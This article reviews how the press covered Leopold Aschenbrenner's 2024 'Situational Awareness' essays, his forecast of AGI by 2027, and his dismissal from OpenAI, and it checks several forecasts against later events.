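# Press reception of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", June to August 2024

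## What did Aschenbrenner publish on 4 June 2024?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published it online on 4 June 2024. He forecast that AI would do the work of expert researchers by about 2027 and far surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade, and that the US government would take charge of its development in the meantime. Dwarkesh Patel released *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview of about four and a half hours, the same day. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner in April, so journalists who covered the series that summer had a workplace dispute to report as well as a forecast to explain.

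Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that the series has five chapters and runs to 50,000 words and 165 pages. Trent Kannegieter called it a "book-sized manuscript" in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. In his announcement, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, Aschenbrenner offered the series as web pages and as a PDF, and summarized nearly every essay in a few sentences.

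### The author

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and started at Columbia University at fifteen. He graduated in 2021 as a nineteen-year-old valedictorian, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He studied mathematics, statistics and economics, and his "About" page lists research on long-run economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In early 2022 he joined the Future Fund, a foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He told Patel that its team of four had expected to give away billions of dollars. The money vanished in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light.

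He then joined OpenAI as one of the first members of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans. The main method for steering chatbots at the time relied on people rating a model's answers. He told Patel that this stops working once a model produces, say, a million lines of code that no rater can follow. The team's task was to find a replacement. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Christiaan Hetzner reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024) that OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its existing computing resources and set a target of four years.

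OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company treated as a leak his sharing of a brainstorming document on preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers. He also said a major reason for the dismissal was a 2023 security memo he had shared with board members, in which he wrote that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign theft. By June he was setting up an investment firm.

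### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. By his narrower test, AGI is a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that such systems will exist by 2027.

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold increase, and half an OOM is slightly more than threefold. AI laboratories have increased the computing power behind their leading models by about half an OOM a year, mostly by spending more. Better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed for a given performance by about half an OOM a year. Because needing less computation has the same effect as having more, he adds the two trends together and calls the total "effective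 compute".

The two halves make one OOM a year. Four years at that pace, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027, give four OOMs, or a 10,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner's own figures are wider, and his best guess is higher:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Trend carried forward four years | Aschenbrenner's range to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
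| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 4 OOMs (10,000-fold) | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 (100,000-fold) |

The extra OOM in Aschenbrenner's best guess depends on how much is spent on computing power. His total of five OOMs includes about two from algorithms and three from computing power. He considers two OOMs of computing power very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. Three would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more, and he calls that only plausible. Yet at the end of the chapter he writes of the full five OOMs, a 100,000-fold gain, as something the industry is about to achieve.

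Aschenbrenner judges that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote at roughly the level of a preschooler, and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student. He argues that another leap of the same size would likely produce models better than people with doctorates. But the earlier leap took at least 4.5 orders of magnitude, and the plain trend gives four, so only the higher estimate yields a second leap of that size. The school-age comparison is also much less precise than the arithmetic, and Aschenbrenner himself calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed".

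Aschenbrenner left a third source of progress out of the count because he could not convert it into the same unit. He called it "unhobbling", meaning the removal of limits on a model's usefulness. Early examples were letting a model reason step by step before it answers and giving it tools such as a web browser. He expected the next gains to come from models that learn the background of a job as a new employee does, work on a problem for the equivalent of weeks instead of minutes, and operate a computer as a person would. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" rather than a better chatbot.

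Aschenbrenner named the data wall, a possible shortage of new text for training larger models, as the main threat to his forecast. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while a large public copy of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. He guessed that laboratories would get round the problem with artificial data and models that learn from their own attempts, but he acknowledged "a very real chance" that progress would stall. In the same chapter, he wrote "We are on course for AGI by 2027" just before "the error bars are large", so a reporter could accurately quote him as confident or cautious.

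### From AGI to the Project

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, assumes that AGI has been achieved. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do AI research, laboratories could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, where they now have a few hundred. He estimates that this millionfold increase in labour would speed up progress only tenfold, because experiments need computing power and the automated researchers would have no more of it than their human predecessors. A tenfold acceleration would compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five or more orders of magnitude, into a year.

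Aschenbrenner argues that progress would become very fast once AI systems do AI research themselves. He calls this the intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965. It would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, perhaps less than a year after AGI. In a slower version, the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate, so the acceleration comes in 2028 and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade.

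The third chapter contains four essays on obstacles. One covers the industrial effort of building a trillion-dollar cluster. Another covers the control of superintelligent systems, which Aschenbrenner considers an unsolved but solvable technical problem. The other two concern China and tie the forecast to national security.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner accuses the leading American laboratories of handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". The secrets are a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished system, and the methods for building it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Thousands of laboratory employees know the methods, and some discuss them at parties. He argues that stolen weights would matter most once AGI exists, but that the methods need protection now because researchers are already working out how to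 get past the "data wall", the shortage of training data. Without better security, he expects key breakthroughs to reach China within 12 to 24 months. On the security of weights, he cites Google DeepMind, which was at level 0 on its own published scale and would need level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states.

*The Free World Must Prevail* explains why a leak would be so grave. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological advantage that let the US-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He concedes that Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but argues that China can make adequate chips and build power stations faster than the United States, so stolen algorithms might be all it lacks. His argument about safety also depends on the size of the lead. With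 a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could pause for six months to check whether its systems are under control.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the US government will run an effort to build superintelligence, which he calls The Project, modelled on the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb. In the chapter of that name, he predicts that the government will become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and that "some form of government AGI project" will exist by 2027 or 2028. He does not think this requires outright nationalisation. The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location.

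Aschenbrenner says there that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting what will happen rather than recommending it. But he soon argues for the Project as well. He says that private companies can neither keep out Chinese spies nor be trusted with such a powerful weapon, and that the Project is "the only sane one" of the available options. He is not sure that a government would run it well, and regards that as the most important open question. In the short last chapter, he considers what follows if he and the people who think like him are right.

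In the introduction to *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimates that "perhaps a few hundred people" understand what is coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, and counts himself among them. He dedicated the series to Sutskever. He states that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip" (San Francisco gossip). He had just left OpenAI, but he did not present the series as a disclosure of the company's secrets.

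### The interview

Patel introduced his guest as "my friend". They had known each other since their student days, and Patel said he had learned much of what he knew about AI from Aschenbrenner and two other people, partly at dinners where they helped him prepare questions for other guests. Aschenbrenner thanks Patel in the introduction to the series. Patel refers to Sutskever's and Leike's departures as the news "of last week", which places the recording in May.

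The conversation begins with the trillion-dollar cluster, then moves on to China, espionage and whether the state or private companies should lead. It turns to Aschenbrenner's life only after two hours and twelve minutes. The chapter on what happened at OpenAI starts at 2:30:35 and lasts less than fifteen minutes, about a twentieth of the recording. Later chapters cover the speed of AI research, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), Germany, Patel's immigration story, the investment firm and the Second World War. The recording ends with a section on Frederick the Great.

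Patel was a friend of Aschenbrenner's but still argued with him. He objected, for instance, that the world has perhaps a hundred times more researchers than a century ago, but progress is not a hundred times faster, and asked why AI research should be different. Aschenbrenner replied that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so it takes more effort just to keep up the pace, and that automation would add effort on a far larger scale.

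He was also slightly less precise about dates in speech than in print. He told Patel that models would match the smartest experts by "2027-2028". His best guess was that true AGI would come with a ten-gigawatt cluster, which he expected in 2028 or perhaps sooner. Patel's episode title includes "2027 AGI".

### The news that spring

Aschenbrenner's name had been in the press before he published anything. Sutskever and Leike both announced on 14 May that they were leaving OpenAI, and the next morning Hetzner placed them at the end of a series of departures that included Aschenbrenner, "reportedly fired for leaking information". Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, but Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as having disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time". Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*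 (2024) that by 17 May the Superalignment team was no longer a separate group, and that OpenAI said its other research teams would absorb the work. VentureBeat reported in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* that at the end of the month the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its own board members.

The headline of that last article refers to an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June, the same day as Aschenbrenner's series. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, six of them anonymously; eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the dangers of AI, and that whistleblower law was little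 help because it deals mainly with illegal acts, while many of the risks are not yet regulated.

They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Aschenbrenner is not among the seven who gave their names. Two of the seven, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had appeared with him in Hetzner's list of departures.

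The technology newsletter Platformer covered the letter and the essays together that same Tuesday in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and traced the new wave of criticism to Sutskever's exit. It found the letter lacking in detail and recommended Aschenbrenner's paper for "a more complete view of the problem".

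## How did the press report his dismissal and his security warning?

For almost two months, the only public account of Aschenbrenner's dismissal came from one anonymous source. The Information, a subscription news site about technology, reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, "for allegedly leaking information". Its reporters wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked, and described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive the previous November. The next day, Hemmadi (2024) relayed the news on the Canadian business site The Logic, in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, and added that OpenAI had not immediately replied to a request for comment.

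The interview with Patel gave reporters a named, first-hand source and a much fuller story. Several of the first articles drew on the fifteen minutes about OpenAI and left out the hours about AI. The articles in the newsletter Transformer, on the technology site Futurism and from the Indian broadcaster NDTV do not mention *Situational Awareness*. They mention his forecast, if at all, only as part of his dispute with OpenAI, which had objected to a line about AGI by 2027–2028 in a document he sent outside the company.

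### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner told Patel that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned the company's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had started pressing them about security. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and he said someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

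The brainstorming document was a separate paper. Aschenbrenner wrote it in a day, a couple of months after the Superalignment team's launch, and sent it to the three outside researchers for comments. It covered the safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He said he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that outsiders could not open the document's link to internal slides. By his account, OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential, it pointed to the line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He did not think the line revealed anything confidential, because the team's public four-year target also ended in 2027.

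OpenAI found the document in the spring of 2024. A lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI, whether the government should be involved in it, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he did during the attempt to remove Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman at the time. The company went through his digital records, spoke to some of his colleagues and dismissed him.

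OpenAI gave other reasons for dismissing Aschenbrenner besides the leak. It said he had been unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. But Aschenbrenner said OpenAI was explicit that the security memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning".

By his account, OpenAI cited the leak as the offence, but the memo was the reason it fired him rather than giving him a lesser penalty. He conceded that he had "ruffled some feathers" and had not always been diplomatic. He also said he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it.

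### How the first articles retold it

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* appeared the day after the interview and follows the sequence closely, with long quotations. The headline gives only one of the two reasons for his firing, and arguably the lesser one, since Aschenbrenner had told Patel that the alleged leak was "the main claim they made". The alleged leak appears in the second paragraph. Transformer added its own interpretation that, by his telling, OpenAI seemed to be looking for a reason to fire him. It also made a small mistake, attributing the four-year horizon to a "Preparedness document" when Aschenbrenner was referring to the announcement of the Superalignment team. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

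Business Insider did get a reply from OpenAI, which other outlets reused. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the issues Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal. The spokesperson added that OpenAI shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with many of his claims about its work. The reply confirms that he had taken concerns to the board, but it does not identify the leak, and it contradicts his account of the memo's role in his dismissal.

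In its summary, NDTV gave the brainstorming document as the cause of Aschenbrenner's dismissal, then quoted him on "the security memo" and on sharing "this memo with the board" without explaining that the memo was a different document. Many readers would reasonably have concluded that he sent the same document to the board and the outside researchers. That makes the leak sound far more serious, because the leaked document would have described weaknesses in OpenAI's security.

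In her Futurism article, *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, Al-Sibai kept the dismissal and the security warning separate but blurred the details. She wrote that Aschenbrenner had shared documents "during a brainstorming session", though he had described sharing one document and had not mentioned a session. She also wrote that HR objected to the line about AGI, but in the interview HR comes up only in connection with the memo. For OpenAI's side of the dismissal, she used its statement to Business Insider.

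These three articles rely on Aschenbrenner's account and, at most, one company statement. None quotes a board member, a colleague or any of the three researchers who received the document. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the warning from HR, the remark about racism and the lawyer's questions.

### The "bidding war"

Futurism's headline featured a different part of the interview, the claim that OpenAI had planned a bidding war for AGI with China and Russia. Al-Sibai quoted Aschenbrenner as saying he had heard "from multiple people" that several years earlier the company's leaders had "laid out a plan to fund and sell AGI" by having the governments of the United States, China and Russia bid against one another. He was surprised that OpenAI would be willing to sell to China and Russia.

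The headline correctly attributes the claim to him, but someone who read only the headline would think he had witnessed the events. He was repeating what others had told him about events from before he joined the company. The headline also leaves out the United States. The article makes both points clear, although a line above it calls his claim a "shocking admission", an odd term for hearsay about other people's conduct. Futurism asked OpenAI about the allegation and printed no answer. Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war* (2024) repeated the story more carefully on 10 June, saying he believed OpenAI had "once considered" such a scheme.

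Much stronger evidence came out almost two years later, in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. It described a proposal known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan", which Landymore summarized for Futurism in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's ethics adviser, suggested an international body to prevent an arms race in AI. Greg Brockman, one of the company's leaders, responded by suggesting that the company play world powers off against each other, possibly through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to give the company money because holding back would be dangerous.

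PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reported that The New Yorker had reviewed documents from the time, and that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said that people had at most discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Marantz said in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that the company defended itself partly by saying it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

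Documents and named participants are much better evidence than Aschenbrenner had, although Clark now works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. They support the core of what he told Patel: OpenAI's leaders did discuss getting rival governments, including China and Russia, to compete to fund the company. But OpenAI abandoned the idea, and the AGI it would have sold did not exist. Futurism's 2024 headline has held up well, even though the story relied on hearsay. Landymore's article mentions neither that headline nor Aschenbrenner.

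International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) relayed a further report from The Atlantic of a plan to give the United States, China and Russia access to OpenAI's future AGI. The article is second-hand and adds little to the documents that The New Yorker had seen.

### The New York Times and the 2023 breach

Aschenbrenner was the only source for the security incident until 4 July 2024, when Cade Metz of The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, according to the article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds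 and stores its AI, and took no information about customers or partners.

Metz relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. They said executives told the staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 but did not make it public or inform the FBI. The executives thought the hacker was a private person and knew of nothing that linked him to another state, so they did not regard the theft as a threat to national security. Some employees worried that China could steal from the company in the same way.

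The German technology site heise noted in *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI* that OpenAI had not explained how the hacker got in, how long he had been reading or how it knew that he was acting alone. The last omission matters most, because the executives' reason for treating the breach as minor depended on his acting alone.

Metz reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on "a recent podcast". OpenAI gave its clearest denial in the same article, where its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She then repeated, almost word for word, the statement that Business Insider had received.

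The article supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a breach occurred but contains no new information about why he lost his job. The table lists each part of his account next to the other evidence from these articles.

| Aschenbrenner's account | Other evidence by early July 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak | One anonymous source in The Information |
| A major security incident took place in 2023 | Two anonymous sources in The New York Times |
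| He took his concerns about security to the board | OpenAI's reply to Business Insider; The New York Times |
| HR gave him a formal warning and called his worry racist | None |
| The leak was a brainstorming document sent to three researchers | None; OpenAI's quoted statements do not describe the leak |
| The memo turned a warning into a dismissal | None; OpenAI denies it |

Metz treated the breach and Aschenbrenner's "incident" as the same event but did not say how he knew, and the dates cast some doubt on the match. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he lost his job just before his equity "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares become their own. This usually comes after a year. If OpenAI followed that practice, he joined in about April 2023 at the earliest, and could hardly have written a memo a few weeks before a breach in the first months of that year. His cliff may have come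 after more than a year, or he may have meant a different incident.

Metz wrote that there was "not much evidence" that AI at the time posed a significant risk to national security. He cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told him that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. He also quoted Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, who thought that even unlikely disasters deserved serious attention if they would be bad enough.

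This judgement does not really address Aschenbrenner's warning, which was about the methods that would later produce AGI. Theft of those methods in 2024 would matter even if the models of the time were harmless. The breach exposed technical discussions on a forum and left the models untouched, so it was close to the theft he feared only if the forum held ideas that valuable. Metz's article does not show whether it did.

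### Errors in the follow-ups

The outlets that rewrote Metz's article introduced mistakes. In its English version, heise placed the attack "at the beginning of the year", which readers in July 2024 would take to mean 2024 instead of 2023. It also wrote that Aschenbrenner expected AGI by the end of the decade, which was his date for superintelligence. But heise did report both Aschenbrenner's claim that he was dismissed because of his warnings about China and OpenAI's statement that it had other reasons.

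On 5 July, Fortune published a more damaging claim in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). The article reported OpenAI's denial, then added that, according to The Information, the company had fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information "to journalists". Gizmodo published the same claim about both Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, also citing The Information. Giving company secrets to reporters is very different from asking three researchers to comment on a draft about safety.

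The free opening of The Information's April report does not support the claim that the leak went to journalists. It mentions leaking but names no recipient, and it states that the content of the leak was unclear. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* summarized the report that April and also said it was unclear what information was involved. In May, Fortune itself had mentioned only a reported leak, with no recipient. The claim about journalists may come from the paywalled part of The Information's article, since both Morris and Gizmodo credit that article. Even then, it would still rest on an anonymous source, and none of OpenAI's quoted statements repeats it. A month before Morris wrote, Aschenbrenner had said the recipients were three outside researchers, which Morris did not mention.

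## Did the press believe in AGI by 2027?

Most outlets that covered the forecast summarized it without judging whether it was right, and several worked from a chatbot-written summary. Three articles argued with Aschenbrenner at length, on 20 June, 2 July and 2 August. As of December 2026, there is enough evidence to check much of the substance of their claims, although his deadline for AGI is still a year away.

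### The summary that GPT-4 wrote

Business Insider had GPT-4 summarize the 165-page essay. The aggregator Best of AI preserves the article's title and an abstract in its entry *Read ChatGPT's take on Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI essay* (2024). On 10 June the Philippine Daily Inquirer turned the summary into a list of eight points in *Former OpenAI researcher shares the next 10 years of AI* (2024). The business site VCPost reworded that list in *Former OpenAI Researcher Publishes 165-Page AI Essay, Expects Human-Level AI by 2027*. The last sentence of VCPost's list matches the Inquirer's word for word, so VCPost probably worked from the Inquirer rather than Business Insider.

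The claims became vaguer with each rewording:

| | Aschenbrenner | Abstract of Business Insider's article | Inquirer | VCPost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Significant US government involvement by 2027–2028 | The US may develop AI further by 2027 or 2028 | The US will continue to advance AI in the coming years |
| Industry | Huge construction of power plants and chip factories for AI | Mobilization for AI, similar to wartime efforts | Countries may use AI to support infrastructure | Countries can use AI to strengthen infrastructure |
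| Computing | Single clusters costing $1 trillion by about 2030 | Investment in trillion-dollar clusters | More corporate and government funding, under the heading "Trillion-dollar AI clusters" | More corporate and government funding |

Aschenbrenner expected the United States to mobilize its industry to build AI, but in both copies the point is reversed, and countries use AI to help their infrastructure. His discussion of The Project is reduced to a remark that the United States will keep working on AI.

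Neither copy mentions the data wall. Both add that the trends may arrive sooner because OpenAI had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But Aschenbrenner had already cited GPT-4o's lower prices in Situational Awareness as evidence of progress. VCPost also misread the title as referring to machines that understand and adapt to their surroundings. The phrase was already familiar in AI circles, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, but Aschenbrenner meant people's awareness of what is coming.

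Windows Central's *Former OpenAI researcher says AGI could be achieved by 2027* also drew on Business Insider, but added its own opinion that the predictions "aren't entirely farfetched". It cited a finding that GPT-4 could beat professional analysts at forecasting company earnings, and a remark by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that newer models might pass the qualifying exams for a doctorate. Neither is much evidence that a model could do a researcher's job. The headline also attributed to Aschenbrenner a complaint about "shiny products" that the article attributes to Leike.

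### Axios and Platformer

The ten takeaways that Axios published on 23 June are mostly direct quotations, so they kept much of what the copies had lost. The first four give the case for AGI by 2027: trust the trend lines, never bet against deep learning, and expect models that can do an AI researcher's work and behave more like a co-worker than a chatbot. The fifth is about the data wall, and the rest cover the jump to superintelligence, a boom that might produce the first $10 trillion company, the leak of secrets to China, superintelligence as the most important US defence project, and how few people see all this coming. Tech Newsday's *No “crack team” coming to save us from AI mistakes* (2024) used some of the same quotations that day, but its headline wrongly called Aschenbrenner a "former OpenAI exec".

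Axios then told its readers that Aschenbrenner held a minority view. Its managing editor, Scott Rosenberg, said Aschenbrenner and many people at OpenAI believed that AGI would "inevitably" develop out of language models. The wider consensus among experts, he said, was that it would not. "Inevitably" is too strong, since the fifth takeaway describes a way the forecast could fail. Axios named no expert and cited no survey to support its claim of a consensus.

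In Lawfare, Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would automate complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060, and all human labour only in the following century. The survey supports Axios on timing, but not on whether language models can lead to AGI. Researchers still disagree about that. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number see language models as a dead end and want new designs.

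Platformer gave the most sympathetic reading, on the day the series came out. It had "heard a lot of this before" and considered the hypotheses as untestable "(for now)" as ever. But it found it hard to finish the series without believing that AI companies should prioritize alignment research and let employees speak about risks. Neither conclusion requires AGI by 2027, so Platformer could recommend the series without accepting its dates.

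Aschenbrenner had made several predictions about test scores, revenue and electricity that could be checked within a year or two, and they are relevant to the objections that followed.

### Hossenfelder on power plants and robots

In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder agreed with much of the series. She thought AI would soon outsmart humans, mainly because the human brain is slow and "makes constant mistakes", and that it would then improve its own algorithms. She also expected AGI to find new drugs and solutions to mathematical problems in the mass of published research that no human has time to read. But she rejected the intelligence explosion because she thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated the limits on energy and data.

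Aschenbrenner expected the largest computing cluster to need ten gigawatts of power by 2028 and a hundred by 2030. A typical power plant delivers about one gigawatt, so meeting that demand would take about ten new plants by the first date and a hundred by the second. Data was another problem, she wrote, because models had already absorbed much of the text online. A better algorithm could not learn what was missing from the data, such as knowledge that people carry in their heads or properties of physical objects that video does not reveal.

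As she read him, Aschenbrenner would send out robots to collect the missing data, and robot factories would build more robot factories. She objected that the factories need materials, and if robots are to mine and transport those too, the robots and the factories depend on each other. Increasing production of an advanced product also requires increasing production of all its components, which means moving things, getting plans approved and waiting for people to act. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider. She thought the robot revolution would take "decades at best".

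She also gave a short history of failed predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, said machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky expected human-level machine intelligence within a few years. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that the technological singularity, an older name for the intelligence explosion, would happen within thirty years.

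Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection about robots in Situational Awareness, arguing that AI researchers work entirely on computers, so AI could speed up their work before anyone solves robotics. He allows that robotics might delay the wider effects by a few years. None of his remedies for the data wall involves robots, and his robot factories come after superintelligence. Hossenfelder's argument about factories is therefore a good objection to the industrial boom he predicts, but it does little to weaken his case for an intelligence explosion.

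Her point about energy is stronger, because automated researchers need electricity too. Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint on supply. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he calculated that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, which forty rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. He conceded that turbines and generators would be harder, but thought $100 billion would pay for the power plants and that efficient ones could be built in about two years. He also thought AGI would probably need only a cluster costing $100 billion or less, so a delay to the 100-gigawatt cluster would not refute his date for AGI.

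Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found substantial support for most of those about technology and infrastructure. He credited Aschenbrenner with naming power rather than chips as the main constraint. But he reported that waiting times for large gas turbines had reached six years, three times as long as Aschenbrenner had allowed for a whole plant. Hossenfelder had described this kind of delay, in which a project waits for a component that nobody can produce quickly.

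Companies have nevertheless started building on a very large scale. Dubach lists a Meta site in Louisiana planned at 7.5 gigawatts, for which the company ordered ten gas plants. Dubach also lists a site in the United Arab Emirates that should eventually reach five gigawatts but was due to have only 0.2 by autumn 2026. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that "10 GW is happening".

AllMind AI's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $20 billion, but the cost of growth looms large* reported that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in operation in 2025, about three times as much as the year before. That is the company's total, whereas Aschenbrenner's one gigawatt for 2026 is for a single training cluster. The growth is close to his trend, but it does not show that anyone can build the ten-gigawatt cluster by 2028.

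### The figures in heise

On 2 July, heise's *Ex-OpenAI employee writes AI essay* named the same two limits, energy and data, and also described robots as supplying the data. It added that progress need not be linear, because nobody quite knows why deep learning works so well. It cited Naila Murray of Meta, who saw clear limits to large language models and did not think making them bigger would produce human intelligence.

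Aschenbrenner relies on a trend rather than a theory of why larger models are better. The trend had held across more than fifteen orders of magnitude of effective compute, and he acknowledges that it could break. Such a long record is good evidence about the next few steps, but heise was right that it is not an explanation.

The article was less reliable on numbers. It said Aschenbrenner had called 100-gigawatt clusters "easy to implement", but he had written "surprisingly doable". The English text is a translation, which may explain the difference. The article usefully illustrated the scale by giving the combined capacity of Germany's power plants, about 253 gigawatts. One such cluster would need around two-fifths of that.

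The more serious mistake was that heise reported OpenAI's revenue as its valuation. According to heise, the company was worth $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, and Aschenbrenner expected a valuation of $10 billion by the end of 2024 or early 2025. Aschenbrenner's figures are annual revenue run rates, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI on track to hit $2bn revenue milestone as growth rockets* (2024) defined as the previous month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Platformer had put OpenAI's valuation at $90 billion in 2023, so heise's figure for February 2024 was too low by a factor of at least 45.

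The error hid one of the easiest forecasts to check. The research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $13 billion in August 2025, and AllMind AI gave a figure of $6 billion for 2024. If revenue grew steadily between those figures, it would have passed $10 billion around the middle of 2025, a few months later than forecast.

Aschenbrenner also extrapolated that a large technology company might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. By that summer, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's run rate was above $40 billion and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion, so they passed $100 billion only when combined.

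### Kannegieter's four leaps of faith

Kannegieter, who worked at an agricultural robotics company, wrote the most detailed rebuttal. He argued that AGI by 2027 depended on four "leaps of faith", and that each of the problems behind them would need new tools and more time. He did not argue that AGI was impossible.

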